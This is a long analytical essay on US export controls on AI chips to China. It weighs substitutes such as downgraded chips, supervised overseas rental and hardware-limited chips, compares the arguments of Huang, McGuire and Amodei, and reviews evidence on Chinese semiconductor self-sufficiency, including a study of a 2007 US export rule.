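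HCFC users were also much more certain of their supply than Chinese buyers of downgraded chips are. American production and imports of HCFC-22 continued until 2020, so anyone who bought an air conditioner in 1990 could expect to refill it for decades. The A800 and H800 were legal to sell to China for about a year. Washington stopped sales of the H20 and then allowed them again within months, and Beijing has also discouraged purchases. A sensible Chinese company would buy downgraded chips while it could and make no long-term plans around them.

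### Supervised rental

Renting compute avoids the loss of performance. A Chinese company could use the newest Nvidia chips in a data centre abroad, while the data centre's owner monitored its use and cut it off if necessary. Chinese companies have already rented compute abroad without much supervision. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* lists overseas data centres among the loopholes through which they reached controlled chips. Since November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know that it provides Chinese companies with more than a small cluster, according to Morrison Foerster's note to clients. If the government granted these licences on condition that the owner monitored its customers, renting could become a substitute.

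Some of the monitoring would be easy. Ansari notes that cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses, for how long, how the chips are connected and how much power they draw. Researchers have used such measurements to train software that recognises AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. But nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. A customer can also divide a job among several providers so that none sees all of it.

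Even perfect detection would show only that a customer was training a model. To learn the model's purpose, the owner of the chips would have to inspect the customer's code and data. After training, the customer can copy the model's weights to its own computers. Rental prevents a rival from accumulating chips and lets the owner stop future use, but it does little about models the rival has already trained.

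For the buyer, renting compute is less secure than owning a downgraded chip. An H20 in a Shanghai data centre keeps working when the export rules change, whereas a foreign cloud provider can cut off a customer the same day. A Chinese bank might accept that risk, along with foreign supervision, to get faster chips, but the Chinese army would not. Supervised rental is therefore most acceptable to the customers the US government is least worried about.

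### Chips with built-in limits

A manufacturer could also try to build the restriction into the chip. The most developed version uses the difference between training and running a model. When many chips train a model together, each calculates corrections, called gradients, to the model's weights and has to share them with the others. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes per correction, the gradients take up about 200 gigabytes at every step unless the developers compress them. A one-page answer from a running model takes up only a few kilobytes.

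Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest exploiting this gap. Their example is a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another but an outside connection so slow that it can carry text but not gradients. The group could run a large model efficiently but could not easily join thousands of other chips to train one. They think this needs only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need physical access to check that nobody had added a faster cable, but no one would have to see the customer's code. The main technical threat to this approach is progress in distributed training, which lets widely separated groups of chips train a model together while exchanging less data.

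Another idea is to ration the calculations a chip can perform. Ansari describes a chip with thousands of small security blocks, each reducing a usage allowance as the chip works. When the allowance ran out, the owner would need a new licence. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. Nvidia's chips already contain counters that record operations, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and software can reach them so easily that a determined owner could defeat them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop secure metering and another four years to deploy it widely.

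A chip that could run models but not help to train large ones would be the candidate most like an HFC, because it would keep a valuable service and remove a particular danger. The danger from running models would remain, since a finished model that can break into computer networks doesn't need to be trained again. A usage allowance limits the amount of computing regardless of purpose, so it reduces the service and the risk together, as a slower chip does.

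Persuading the buyer to accept such a chip might be harder than designing it. A component that lets a foreign authority limit or stop a chip looks to its owner like a threat to the data centre. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20, though the company denied there were any. They would be unlikely to welcome a chip with an acknowledged one. Open designs that both countries could inspect might help, and so might limits that applied equally to American data centres. Scher and Thiergart have that kind of mutual agreement in mind, which would require much less trust than a one-sided sale by the country imposing the controls.

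### Finished models

Most organisations that use AI want a document translated or a program written, and they can get that by subscribing to someone else's model. They don't particularly want to own chips. Similarly, customers who switched from aerosol deodorants to roll-ons still got the result they wanted. Andersen and colleagues found that most former uses of ozone-depleting substances ended without needing a chemically similar replacement, and the same could be true of most civilian demand for chips.

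The proposal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* relies on this distinction. Countries would limit the number of calculations used in AI training, while people kept access to current AI applications that its authors consider safe. Users would keep nearly all of the service they have today but give up the prospect of more capable models.

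Access through a subscription also removes some of the risk, because the provider can refuse dangerous requests and close the accounts of people who misuse the model. But customers can conceal their purpose or train their own models on its answers. If the provider instead publishes the weights, customers again need chips to run the model, and they can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

China would be unlikely to buy access to American models under the present controls. OpenAI cut off developers in China in July 2024, and a government that had connected its hospitals and ministries to a foreign model could lose access in the same way. China also wants to develop frontier AI itself, which a subscription would not allow it to do. For a country that lacks that ambition and is on good terms with the provider, finished models may substitute for at least some of the chips it would otherwise want.

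### More efficient algorithms

Developers who are short of chips can find ways to do more with each one. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Chinese laboratories are adapting to hardware limits this way, and cites DeepSeek's memory savings as an example, though it accepts that the controls do limit Chinese companies' compute. A better algorithm can provide the same service with fewer chips. It is also the only substitute the buyer can rely on completely, because no foreign government can revoke a method that Chinese engineers already know.

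Training an AI model on fewer chips does not reduce the risk that led to the controls, because the United States fears what the finished model can do. Using less was a real solution for CFCs because the gas itself caused the harm. A refrigerator that leaked half as much gas did half the damage and kept food just as cold. A method that trains the same AI model on half the chips leaves its capabilities unchanged and makes it cheaper to produce, which is why Ansari counts algorithmic efficiency among the main threats to attempts to govern AI through compute.

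Efficiency doesn't remove the reason to make more chips either. Developers who learn to train today's model on half their chips can use the other half to train a better one, and each additional chip becomes more valuable to them.

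## Three views of what chip export controls do to China

Most people who argue about chip export controls agree that China wants to make its own AI accelerators, but they disagree about what the controls do. Some think they speed up Chinese self-sufficiency, the ability to meet domestic demand without foreign chips, tools or components. Others think they slow Chinese AI, because China's factories will take years to replace the missing chips. Still others think China would have built the industry whatever Washington did, so the controls mostly affect how much compute Chinese companies have in the meantime.

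The same person can hold more than one of these views. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wants strict controls and also expects China to build its own chips eventually. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, wants to sell to China but accepts some limits. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told the Senate Banking Committee that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country.

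### The case that controls speed self-sufficiency

At a trade show in Taipei in May 2025, Huang called the controls "a failure". He said Chinese companies were already talented and determined, and that the controls "gave them the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to move faster, according to Fortune (2025). He made a similar case to two House committees on 1 December 2026. In his prepared remarks, he warned that restricting American suppliers could leave Huawei with a protected home market in which to build up its scale, technology and standards, according to a summary in EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

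In effect, the controls shield Chinese chipmakers from foreign competition, as a Chinese import ban would. A Chinese internet company that can buy Nvidia chips has little reason to buy Huawei's Ascends, which are slower and have less mature software. Without access to Nvidia, it buys what Huang, in a remark DW reported, called the "second best" option, and its money helps pay for Huawei's next design. SMIC also benefits, because a foundry needs steady orders to raise its yield, which it does largely by running many wafers through the same process and tracing the faults.

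Captive customers also help Huawei fix its product. Many AI developers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. Moving a model to Huawei's Ascend chips means rewriting parts of it and tracking down new faults, which few companies would choose to do. A company with no alternative has its own engineers work on the faults and reports them to Huawei, which makes the move easier for the next customer.

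The analyst Dan Wang made a related point in Foreign Affairs in 2021, after the United States had restricted Huawei but before it restricted AI chips for all of China. He wrote that China's leading technology companies had preferred American components because they were better than domestic ones, whatever their government wanted. Washington made that supply unreliable, which gave the companies the same interest in domestic suppliers that Beijing had. Rene Haas, the chief executive of the British chip designer Arm, similarly told Bloomberg in 2025 that narrower access to technology forces rival ecosystems to grow.

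Government money adds to the effect. In the CSIS essay on the limits of chip controls, Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell write that until recently Beijing spent most of its chip budget on manufacturing and assumed that Western technology would remain available. Now it also spends heavily on research. A Shanghai state investment company is backing the GPU designer Biren Technology in order to replace chips that Nvidia and AMD may not sell to China. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell expect Chinese products to be less efficient and less profitable than Western ones but nearly as good, which would be enough to win customers and pay for the next round of investment. American and allied companies meanwhile lose revenue that used to pay for their own research, and their smaller presence in China makes it harder for them to follow what Chinese chipmakers are doing.

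The CSIS paper also rejects the comparison with Western controls on the Soviet Union. Those controls covered technologies such as aircraft engines, which were large and changed slowly, and the United States sold the Soviets little besides grain. Chips are tiny, factories make them by the million, and smugglers can hide them inside other equipment. The paper considers controls on chipmaking machines more likely to work, because the machines are heavy, few in number, and difficult to install and maintain.

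The essay is less convincing about what caused China's progress. Its examples, the latest from March 2025, include experimental transistors and a carbon-nanotube chip from university laboratories, which are a long way from mass production. The essay does not estimate how much China would have achieved without the controls. It does not argue for abolishing them, and it says that keeping the most advanced technology from China makes sense for national security. But it calls the controls "at best a short-term palliative" and asks for much more public spending on American chip research.

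Huang also worries about markets outside China. "Shielding Chinese chipmakers from US competition only strengthens them abroad," he told investors in 2025, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), an Associated Press story. He compares the danger with 5G, the mobile-network technology in which Huawei became a leading supplier. The comparison is loose, because Huawei was already strong in mobile networks before the United States restricted it in 2019. But it shows his fear that countries building their first large data centres will choose Chinese equipment and then find it expensive to switch.

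*DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips*, a Brookings (2025) commentary, goes further and suggests that the controls may be speeding up Chinese AI itself, because engineers short of compute learn to use it more efficiently. That is harder to believe, since developers with plenty of chips also gain from using them well, and DeepSeek could have applied the same methods to a larger cluster if it had owned one. The argument that controls help Chinese chipmakers does not depend on this claim.

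Nvidia would profit from the policy Huang recommends. He has valued China's AI market at $50 billion. Arm licenses its designs to Chinese companies, and Howell is a trade lawyer specialising in semiconductors. The Chinese government also has reasons to want Americans to believe that the controls are backfiring. In November 2026 its newspaper Global Times ran a story, *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress*, whose headline cites unnamed experts as saying that American pressure could speed the shift to domestic chips.

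### The case that controls slow Chinese AI

Chris McGuire, one of Huang's most detailed critics, worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* presents an interview with him as an answer to Huang's remark that China is "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking.

McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. The United States has a large lead only in compute, so denying China compute can have the most effect.

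McGuire responds to the point about captive markets by arguing that customers do not help a factory that cannot fill their orders. SMIC cannot use money from Chinese buyers to get an EUV machine, so it must use slower and more wasteful DUV methods. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is another obstacle. He cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could obtain far more logic dies in 2025 than it could turn into finished accelerators, because it was short of memory. Huawei hopes to make up for weaker chips by producing more of them, but that requires factory capacity, which the controls on tools limit.

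By McGuire's figures, the compute used to train a leading model has grown about fourfold a year since 2018, so a Chinese chip industry that expanded steadily could still meet a smaller share of domestic demand each year. Huang presents Huawei as a rising competitor, but McGuire says "it is evidence that the controls are working". *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, likewise calls the chip shortage the most significant threat to China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.

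This shortage would matter much less if China could catch up in a few years and nothing important happened in between. Amodei (2025) argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that this interval was crucial. He was writing in January 2025, when DeepSeek had just come close to the best American models at lower cost and many commentators took this as proof that the controls had failed. He replied that when training becomes cheaper, developers tend to spend more to train better models. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. If China couldn't get that many, he argued, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while. Since AI can help build better AI, he wrote, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

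The argument therefore depends on how AI develops. If models improve gradually and rivals copy one another within months, China would lose some customers and money during a three-year chip shortage. If AI greatly accelerates its own development, the same shortage might determine who leads for a long time afterwards. Theft could also shorten any lead, because a thief who copies a model's weights doesn't have to train the model, but would still need chips to run it for millions of users or to put thousands of copies to work on research.

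Supporters of the controls do not generally claim that the controls can stop China altogether. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* treats them as critical to American strategy but says their success depends on Washington preventing large-scale smuggling and keeping Huawei and SMIC from offering a viable alternative to Nvidia and TSMC. The paper concludes that on both counts controls can "at best slow and disrupt" Chinese efforts.

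Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary whose department wrote the 2022 rules, told a defence conference in December 2023 that China must not get the most advanced chips, and threatened to ban any chip that a company redesigned to fall below the limits. A year later she told The Wall Street Journal that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand" and that investment at home mattered more. The two statements are compatible if the controls only delay China, but the second implies that the delay is worth much less than Amodei thinks.

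Advocates of strict controls have interests too. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and other Chinese developers, and would gain if they had less compute. McGuire is defending a policy of the administration he served. The chairmen of the two House committees that questioned Huang used the release of the transcript to demand a new export-control law before the end of the year, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). *Nvidia's China Contradiction Versus the National-Security Oligarchy* (Chow, 2026) suggests an alliance of convenience, in which national-security officials want AI for an arms race with China and want wealthy technology companies as political backers.

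### The case that China would have built the chips anyway

In January 2026 Amodei rejected the idea that sales could keep China dependent on American chips. "They are determined to develop their native chip industry one way or another," he wrote in a blog post quoted in the Associated Press story. He expected this to take many years and thought that selling chips would only be "giving them a big boost during that time". In July he said that the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them.

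If he is right, the controls don't cause the main harm that Huang attributes to them. A strong Chinese competitor will emerge with or without them, and every chip Nvidia sells before then gives China compute without preventing this. Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial firm Gavekal, has compared Nvidia's approach to that of a drug dealer who hooks a customer to gain power over him. But the Chinese government can see this plan too, and after the cut-off of Huawei and the reversals over the H20, it would be odd for Beijing to rely on American supply.

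Some of Huang's allies acknowledge that China is promoting its own chipmakers but still think the export controls help them. In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, Mueller points out that China launched a $47 billion chip investment fund in May 2024 and that its government has steered companies away from Nvidia. He thinks the United States is creating the rival it fears, because the controls push Chinese companies towards local suppliers. He also accuses the leading American AI laboratories of supporting controls to protect themselves from competition.

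Mueller's position makes sense because the Chinese state wanted independence, while Chinese companies wanted the best chips at a reasonable price. A government can finance factories more easily than it can make thousands of private engineers choose an inferior chip and spend months making it work. On this account, Beijing's plans came first, and the controls supplied the willing customers those plans had lacked. The 2024 fund does not settle the matter, since Beijing launched it 19 months after the October 2022 rules and may have been responding to them.

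China's recent behaviour is better evidence that sales would not have kept it dependent. When Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 in 2025, McGuire thought it was almost certainly bargaining for a better chip. Washington then offered the much stronger H200, and Beijing restricted that as well. In the quarter that ended in July 2026, shipments of H200s to China brought in less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to EconoTimes. Beijing may still be holding out for Blackwell chips, but it has been willing to leave its own companies short of compute, which keeps customers for Huawei. That counts against McGuire's reading of the H20 episode and Huang's hope that access to American chips would keep China dependent on them.

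However, neither McGuire's forecast nor Huang's has been fully tested. McGuire warned that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own industry could make in a single year until 2028 or later, but China received nowhere near that many. Huang could argue that years of restrictions had already persuaded Beijing not to rely on American chips by the time Washington offered a good one.

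"Anyway" also doesn't specify a date. If China's industry matched Nvidia in either 2030 or 2045, that would confirm that China was determined, but the consequences for the United States would be very different. Amodei's claim is about what China intends, and the controls could still have sped up or delayed the result by several years.

### How the controls could do both

*Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026), in The Straits Times, describes both effects of the November 2026 rules. The rules would probably slow the development of Chinese models, and the internet companies Tencent and Alibaba were warning of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans. China was also pushing harder for self-reliance. Both effects can occur together because an industry's growth over a decade and the compute available in a particular year are different quantities.

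Some invented numbers show how much they can differ. Suppose that in the first year China could import 100 units of compute and make 10 at home, and that without controls both amounts would grow by 30 per cent a year. A complete ban removes the imports but brings domestic chipmakers enough customers and state money to increase their output by 80 per cent a year.

| Year | Home-made compute, no controls | Total compute, no controls | Total compute under a ban, all home-made |
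|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 110 | 10 |
| 5 | 29 | 314 | 105 |
| 9 | 82 | 897 | 1,102 |

By the fifth year, the ban has made China's chip industry more than three times as large as it would otherwise have been, as Huang warns. But Chinese developers get only a third of the compute they would have had, as McGuire says. Annual supply under the ban overtakes supply without it only in the ninth year.

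If *M* is the first year's imports, *D* the first year's domestic output, *g* the industry's growth rate under the ban and *h* the growth rate of everything without it, the number of years before supply under the ban catches up is:

ln((M + D) / D) ÷ ln((1 + g) / (1 + h))

With the figures above, this comes to about 7.4 years after the first. If the ban raises growth only to 50 per cent, the wait is almost 17 years. The length of the shortage therefore depends heavily on how much faster the controls make Chinese chipmakers grow, which is what Huang and McGuire disagree about most.

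The view that China would have built the chips anyway corresponds to a domestic industry that grows by 80 per cent a year with or without a ban. In that case the ban only removes imports, so it never leaves China with more compute than it would otherwise have had.

The example treats the controls as a single policy, but Washington could separate the rules on chips from the rules on chipmaking tools. Selling chips while withholding tools would help Chinese AI but deprive Chinese chipmakers of customers and equipment, and the opposite policy would have roughly the reverse effect. Huang's argument is mostly about chips, whereas Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to keeping America's lead. Someone could consistently accept Huang's reasoning about chips and McGuire's about tools.

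Smuggling weakens both effects, because a smuggled chip adds to Chinese compute and may take a sale from Huawei. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips that draw more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells data on the chip market, so it has a commercial interest in the attention such figures attract, but the trade statistics they cite are public. If the estimate is roughly right, the controls have given Huawei a less captive market than Huang suggests and left Chinese developers with more compute than official sales figures show.

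### Four questions that divide the views

The controls could help Chinese chipmakers and hurt Chinese AI developers at the same time, so evidence of one effect does not refute the other. For example, Huawei could release a new chip while DeepSeek still complains that chips are scarce. The three views lead to different predictions on four more specific questions. The last question is about later limits on AI, including limits that both countries might accept. Huang, McGuire and Amodei argue mainly about which country will lead, so the answers to that question are extrapolated from their reasoning.

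| Question | If controls speed self-sufficiency | If controls slow Chinese AI | If China would have built the chips anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would China have built its own chips without the controls? | Much more slowly, because its companies would have kept buying from Nvidia | Perhaps, but its lack of tools and memory matters more than its motives | Yes, on a broadly similar timetable |
| How good are Chinese chips, and how many can China make? | They improve quickly and soon win customers at home and abroad | They stay well behind Nvidia's and in short supply while the controls on tools hold | They lag for many years and then become competitive |
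| Has the shortage of chips slowed Chinese AI? | Only for a time, because developers adapt and domestic supply grows | Yes, and more so as leading models need more compute | Yes, until domestic supply catches up, and imports would ease the shortage |
| What would a separate Chinese chip supply do to later limits on AI? | The United States loses its influence over Chinese compute early, through its own policy | The United States keeps that influence for some years and can use it in negotiations | The influence was always temporary, and selling chips would not have preserved it |

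## Would China have built its own chips without the controls?

The Chinese government set out to end its dependence on foreign chips at least twelve years before the US government cut a large Chinese company off from American ones, so the controls did not create that goal. But they may have made Chinese customers willing to buy Chinese chips and chipmaking tools, which years of subsidies had not done. Nobody can observe a China without controls, so the evidence has to come from the timing of policies and market shares, and from studies of Chinese companies that lost access to American goods.

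### Chinese chip policy before 2018

China's 2006 national science plan called for self-sufficiency in chip technology and launched large state projects to pursue it. In 2015, Made in China 2025, a ten-year programme for advanced manufacturing, set more detailed goals. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, by Gregory Allen for CSIS, lists the targets in the programme's technical roadmap. By 2020, Chinese companies were to supply half of the equipment for making chips at 90 to 32 nanometres. By 2025, they were to supply 30 per cent of the equipment for 20 to 14 nanometres and produce immersion DUV machines, which print finer features by putting water between the lens and the wafer. They were to produce an EUV machine by 2030. Beijing adopted all these targets while Chinese companies could still buy most American chips freely.

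The government backed its targets with money. In 2014 it set up the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known in the industry as the Big Fund, which bought a stake in the toolmaker AMEC the next year. Naura, another leading toolmaker, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. Allen cites that sum as proof that generous support came before the Biden administration's controls. It did, but Washington had already restricted Huawei and SMIC by 2021, so the payment to Naura is weak evidence of what Beijing would have spent without any controls. The 2006 plan, the 2014 fund and the 2015 roadmap are much better evidence.

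The results before the controls were modest. Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell estimate in CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* that public funding since 2014 came to about $150 billion. The programme's target was for domestic producers to supply 70 per cent of the chips China used by the end of 2025, but they supplied about 30 per cent that year. Chinese suppliers had only 10 to 15 per cent of their home market for chipmaking equipment before the controls, because chip factories preferred foreign machines that they knew would work.

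Subsidies also did not necessarily pull China away from American technology. *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2024) compared how often Chinese and American patents cite each other with how often they cite patents from their own country. In sectors that Beijing had named "strategic emerging industries" in 2012, companies became more closely connected to American technology. They gained cash and stock-market value, but the study found no improvement in their productivity or innovation. Across the economy, China's dependence on American technology peaked around 2009 and had been declining for almost a decade before the first big controls, according to Han and colleagues' 2026 summary of the work.

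Allen also points to solar panels and electric cars. The United States put no export controls on the machines that make solar cells, and China now dominates production of both the cells and the machines. Tesla trained Chinese suppliers for its Shanghai factory, and those suppliers now sell to its competitors. These cases refute the idea that Chinese industries catch up only when foreigners cut them off. They are less useful for forecasting chips, since Allen himself considers chipmaking equipment far more complex than solar equipment. A Chinese solar company could start with cheap, simple machines and improve them, but a foundry that tries out a poor etching machine may ruin wafers that have already been through hundreds of other steps.

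### The shock of 2018

In April 2018 the United States barred American companies from selling chips to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. Chinese leaders treated the ban as a turning point. The central government told local governments to "do everything in their power" to promote the chip industry. Tencent's chairman, Pony Ma, said that China's advanced mobile payments counted for little without its own chips and operating systems.

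Companies that Washington had not yet restricted began to prepare. In 2019, when no significant American controls applied to it, the memory maker YMTC started a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain. The work occupied more than 800 people full time at the company and its suppliers. YMTC still had its American machines, but it no longer counted on getting future ones. As in the worked example of a state choosing between building and buying, confidence in future supply mattered as much as the quality of the product.

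After October 2022 Beijing put more money and more pressure behind the same goals. In 2024 it launched the $47 billion third phase of the Big Fund, though officials have been slow to spend the money after corruption scandals in the earlier phases. American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) describes a second fund, launched in late 2025, that is meant to raise up to 1 trillion yuan ($144 billion) for chips, AI and other "hard tech" and to wait 15 to 20 years for returns. The industry ministry also reportedly told telecommunications operators in 2024 to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027.

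The American Affairs essay disputes the common claim that China always pursued self-reliance in chips aggressively. Its author, a long-time analyst of the industry, argues that without the controls, Chinese foundries would have stayed reluctant to use inferior domestic machines because they had to compete with the best in the world. The essay says the October 2022 rules "added rocket fuel" to toolmakers' efforts to get into those factories. It predicts that by 2028 every new Chinese chip factory will be able to run with half of its tools made in China, even without government support. Before October 2022, according to the essay, Chinese engineers would have considered that timetable undesirable and impractical.

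This is informed testimony about what factory managers wanted, and it agrees with Dan Wang's observation that Chinese technology companies used to prefer American components whatever their government thought. But it is still one analyst's judgement about what would have happened without the controls, though market shares offer a partial check.

### The domestic share of tools and AI chips

Estimates of the share of chipmaking equipment that Chinese suppliers provide in China have risen sharply, but only recently.

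| Period | Chinese suppliers' share of equipment bought in China | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | 10–15% | Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell, CSIS |
| 2023 | 9.6% | Allen, CSIS |
| 2023 | 15% | Bernstein, a research firm that Allen cites |
| 2024 | 25% | Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell |
| 2025 | 35% | Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell |

Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell attribute the jump to the controls. The timing is consistent with that, because a factory needs a year or more to test a new machine before using it in production. But the share had barely changed by 2023, five years after the ZTE ban, and the estimates come from different sources that may count different things.

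Stockpiling makes the figures harder to interpret. Chinese factories bought far more foreign equipment than they needed while they still could, and in mid-2024 the chief executives of two Dutch toolmakers, ASML and ASM, expected those purchases to fall. In a hypothetical case, if Chinese factories spent 85 on foreign tools and 15 on domestic ones in a year of stockpiling, then cut foreign spending to 40 the next year while domestic spending stayed the same, the domestic share would rise from 15 to 27 per cent. This effect could explain some of the recent increase but is unlikely to explain all of it, since Chinese companies now supply 40 per cent of the market for etching and thin-film deposition tools, and Naura reportedly supplies 60 per cent of certain types of furnaces on SMIC's 28-nanometre lines.

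Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell also write that the 35 per cent share exceeds the Made in China 2025 target of 30 per cent. But in Allen's list, that target is for equipment at 20 to 14 nanometres, and the recent gains probably come from equipment for older processes, so China may well have missed the original target.

Research spending supports a different conclusion from market share. Allen collected the accounts of the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers. Their research budgets grew extremely fast from 2015 and somewhat more slowly after 2021. If the 2022 controls had set off the boom, growth should have accelerated. Allen suggests that the restrictions of 2018 to 2020 made Chinese customers and officials want domestic equipment, while toolmakers could still buy American parts and advice. The 2022 rules cut off those parts and advice when enthusiasm for domestic equipment was already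 near its limit. He calls this explanation only plausible. The accounts also exclude Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, which may have received much of the new money after 2022.

The research firm TrendForce forecast that Chinese suppliers would have half of China's AI chip market in 2026. In a market short of chips, that share can mean many Chinese chips or very few foreign ones, and the controls directly removed most of Nvidia's sales. Still, at least nine Chinese designers have each shipped or taken orders for more than 10,000 AI chips. The internet company Alibaba, the sort of customer that used to buy from Nvidia, has reportedly delivered over 100,000 of one model.

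### Beijing's limits on the H20 and H200

China discouraged purchases of American chips both times Washington offered to sell it good ones, which suggests that American controls were not the main reason for this shift. When Washington let sales of the H20 resume in the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors and discouraged companies from buying. After President Trump approved sales of the much stronger H200 that December, the Chinese government urged companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary" and reportedly planned a cap on imports.

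Beijing relaxed its stance slightly in July 2026, when officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could apply to buy H200s if they stated how many they wanted and why (*China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says*, The Straits Times, 2026). The total might be less than 200,000. The South Korean journalist 권 reported in *中, 알리바바·딥시크에 엔비디아 H200 구매 허용 추진* (2026) that companies could use the H200s only to train models and would have to run finished models on Chinese chips. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) saw this as a temporary measure to relieve a bottleneck in training, with self-sufficiency still the goal.

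By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s on the mainland, a tenth of what Washington had cleared each of them to buy. Beijing wanted the rest kept outside the mainland to support domestic chipmakers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), a Reuters story based on Financial Times reporting. Regulators told companies they could ship the chips to Hong Kong, which is outside the mainland's customs border.

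The condition on training shows how Beijing balanced the two aims. Officials evidently thought Chinese chips could not yet replace Nvidia's for training, so they let in a limited number of Nvidia chips. Running finished models is less demanding on the hardware, and they reserved that business for Huawei and its domestic competitors. Jensen Huang complains that American controls give Huawei a protected home market. By 2026 the Chinese government was protecting that market itself, and more American sales could not have ended the protection without Beijing's consent.

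Allen reached a similar conclusion in 2024, before either offer. He wrote that no change in American policy would persuade China to stop trying to replace American equipment. He compared the situation to an imaginary American offer to sell China nuclear submarines. In his example, China would buy the submarines, copy them, and keep paying its own shipyards to catch up, because it would never expect the sales to last.

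The comparison with submarines leaves out private customers. Navies buy submarines for the state, but Alibaba and Tencent are companies that bought Nvidia chips for years because they worked better, and Beijing's earlier pressure on companies to choose domestic chips had disappointing results. The experience with the H20 and H200 is good evidence that lifting the controls now would not end China's drive for its own chips, but it is weak evidence about what would have happened if Washington had never imposed them. By 2025 Chinese officials had seen the ZTE ban, the cut-off of Huawei and three rounds of chip rules, and resuming sales could not restore their earlier trust in American suppliers.

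### The goods that a 2007 rule left out

A better test would compare companies that lost American supplies with similar companies that did not. The October 2022 rules applied to all of China at once, so they left no obvious comparison group. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses an earlier American rule that did leave a comparison group.

In June 2007 the Bureau of Industry and Security began to require licences for certain goods if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were destined for military use in China. A 2006 draft of the rule had covered 77 product categories. After industry complained, officials reviewed each category's military usefulness, the size of American exports and whether other countries sold the same thing, and they dropped 18 categories. Electrical machinery, which includes semiconductors, was the largest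 group among the 59 that remained.

Liu and colleagues compared Chinese companies that had imported any of the 59 before 2007 with companies that had imported only the 18. They had 10,382 companies in all and data from 2000 to 2013. The method is the same difference-in-differences that Dugoua used for CFC substitutes. In simplified form, for company *f* in year *t*:

Outcome(f,t) = β × Restricted(f) × From2007(t) + company effect + county-year effect + earlier traits × year + error

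*Restricted* is 1 for importers of the controlled goods. The county-year effect controls for local booms and policies. The earlier traits, such as sales growth and past patenting, keep fast-growing companies from driving the result. β is again the change that remains after these controls.

| Outcome | Change relative to comparison companies |
|---|---|
| Imports of controlled goods from the United States | −89.5% |
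| Imports of controlled goods from all countries | −55.4% |
| Spending on research and development (R&D) | +49.1% |
| All patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to the controlled goods | +65.1% |
| Number of active inventors | +30.4% |
| Sales | −3.4% |

Importers replaced some, but not most, of the lost American goods from elsewhere. They patented more in both the restricted fields and unrelated ones, which suggests that many redesigned their products to do without the missing parts. Private companies accounted for most of the response. Patents that the Chinese patent office later granted rose similarly, which makes simple copying an unlikely explanation.

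The researchers also looked at Chinese companies that sold the controlled kinds of goods to the affected importers. Patent applications related to those goods rose by 361 per cent among 1,321 such suppliers, compared with 677 suppliers of the goods that officials had dropped. The percentage is so large partly because the base was only about 0.02 applications per supplier per year. The increase was 0.07, or one additional application a year for every 14 suppliers. The suppliers' other patent applications did not increase significantly, so they concentrated on what foreigners had stopped selling.

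The export controls, like the restrictions on CFCs, directed research towards replacing what had become scarce. But the Chinese suppliers were working on the same goods that Washington wanted to keep from the Chinese military.

When Liu and colleagues matched each affected company with its closest counterpart, the rise in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant, though the rise in patents was. A third method, which could use only the far smaller number of companies with complete records, gave similar estimates, but only some were significant. The choice of goods may also have skewed the results, because officials kept the ones with more military value. These were more often electronic, and Chinese electronics companies were patenting heavily in those years for other reasons. The matched comparison partly corrects for this by taking industry into account.

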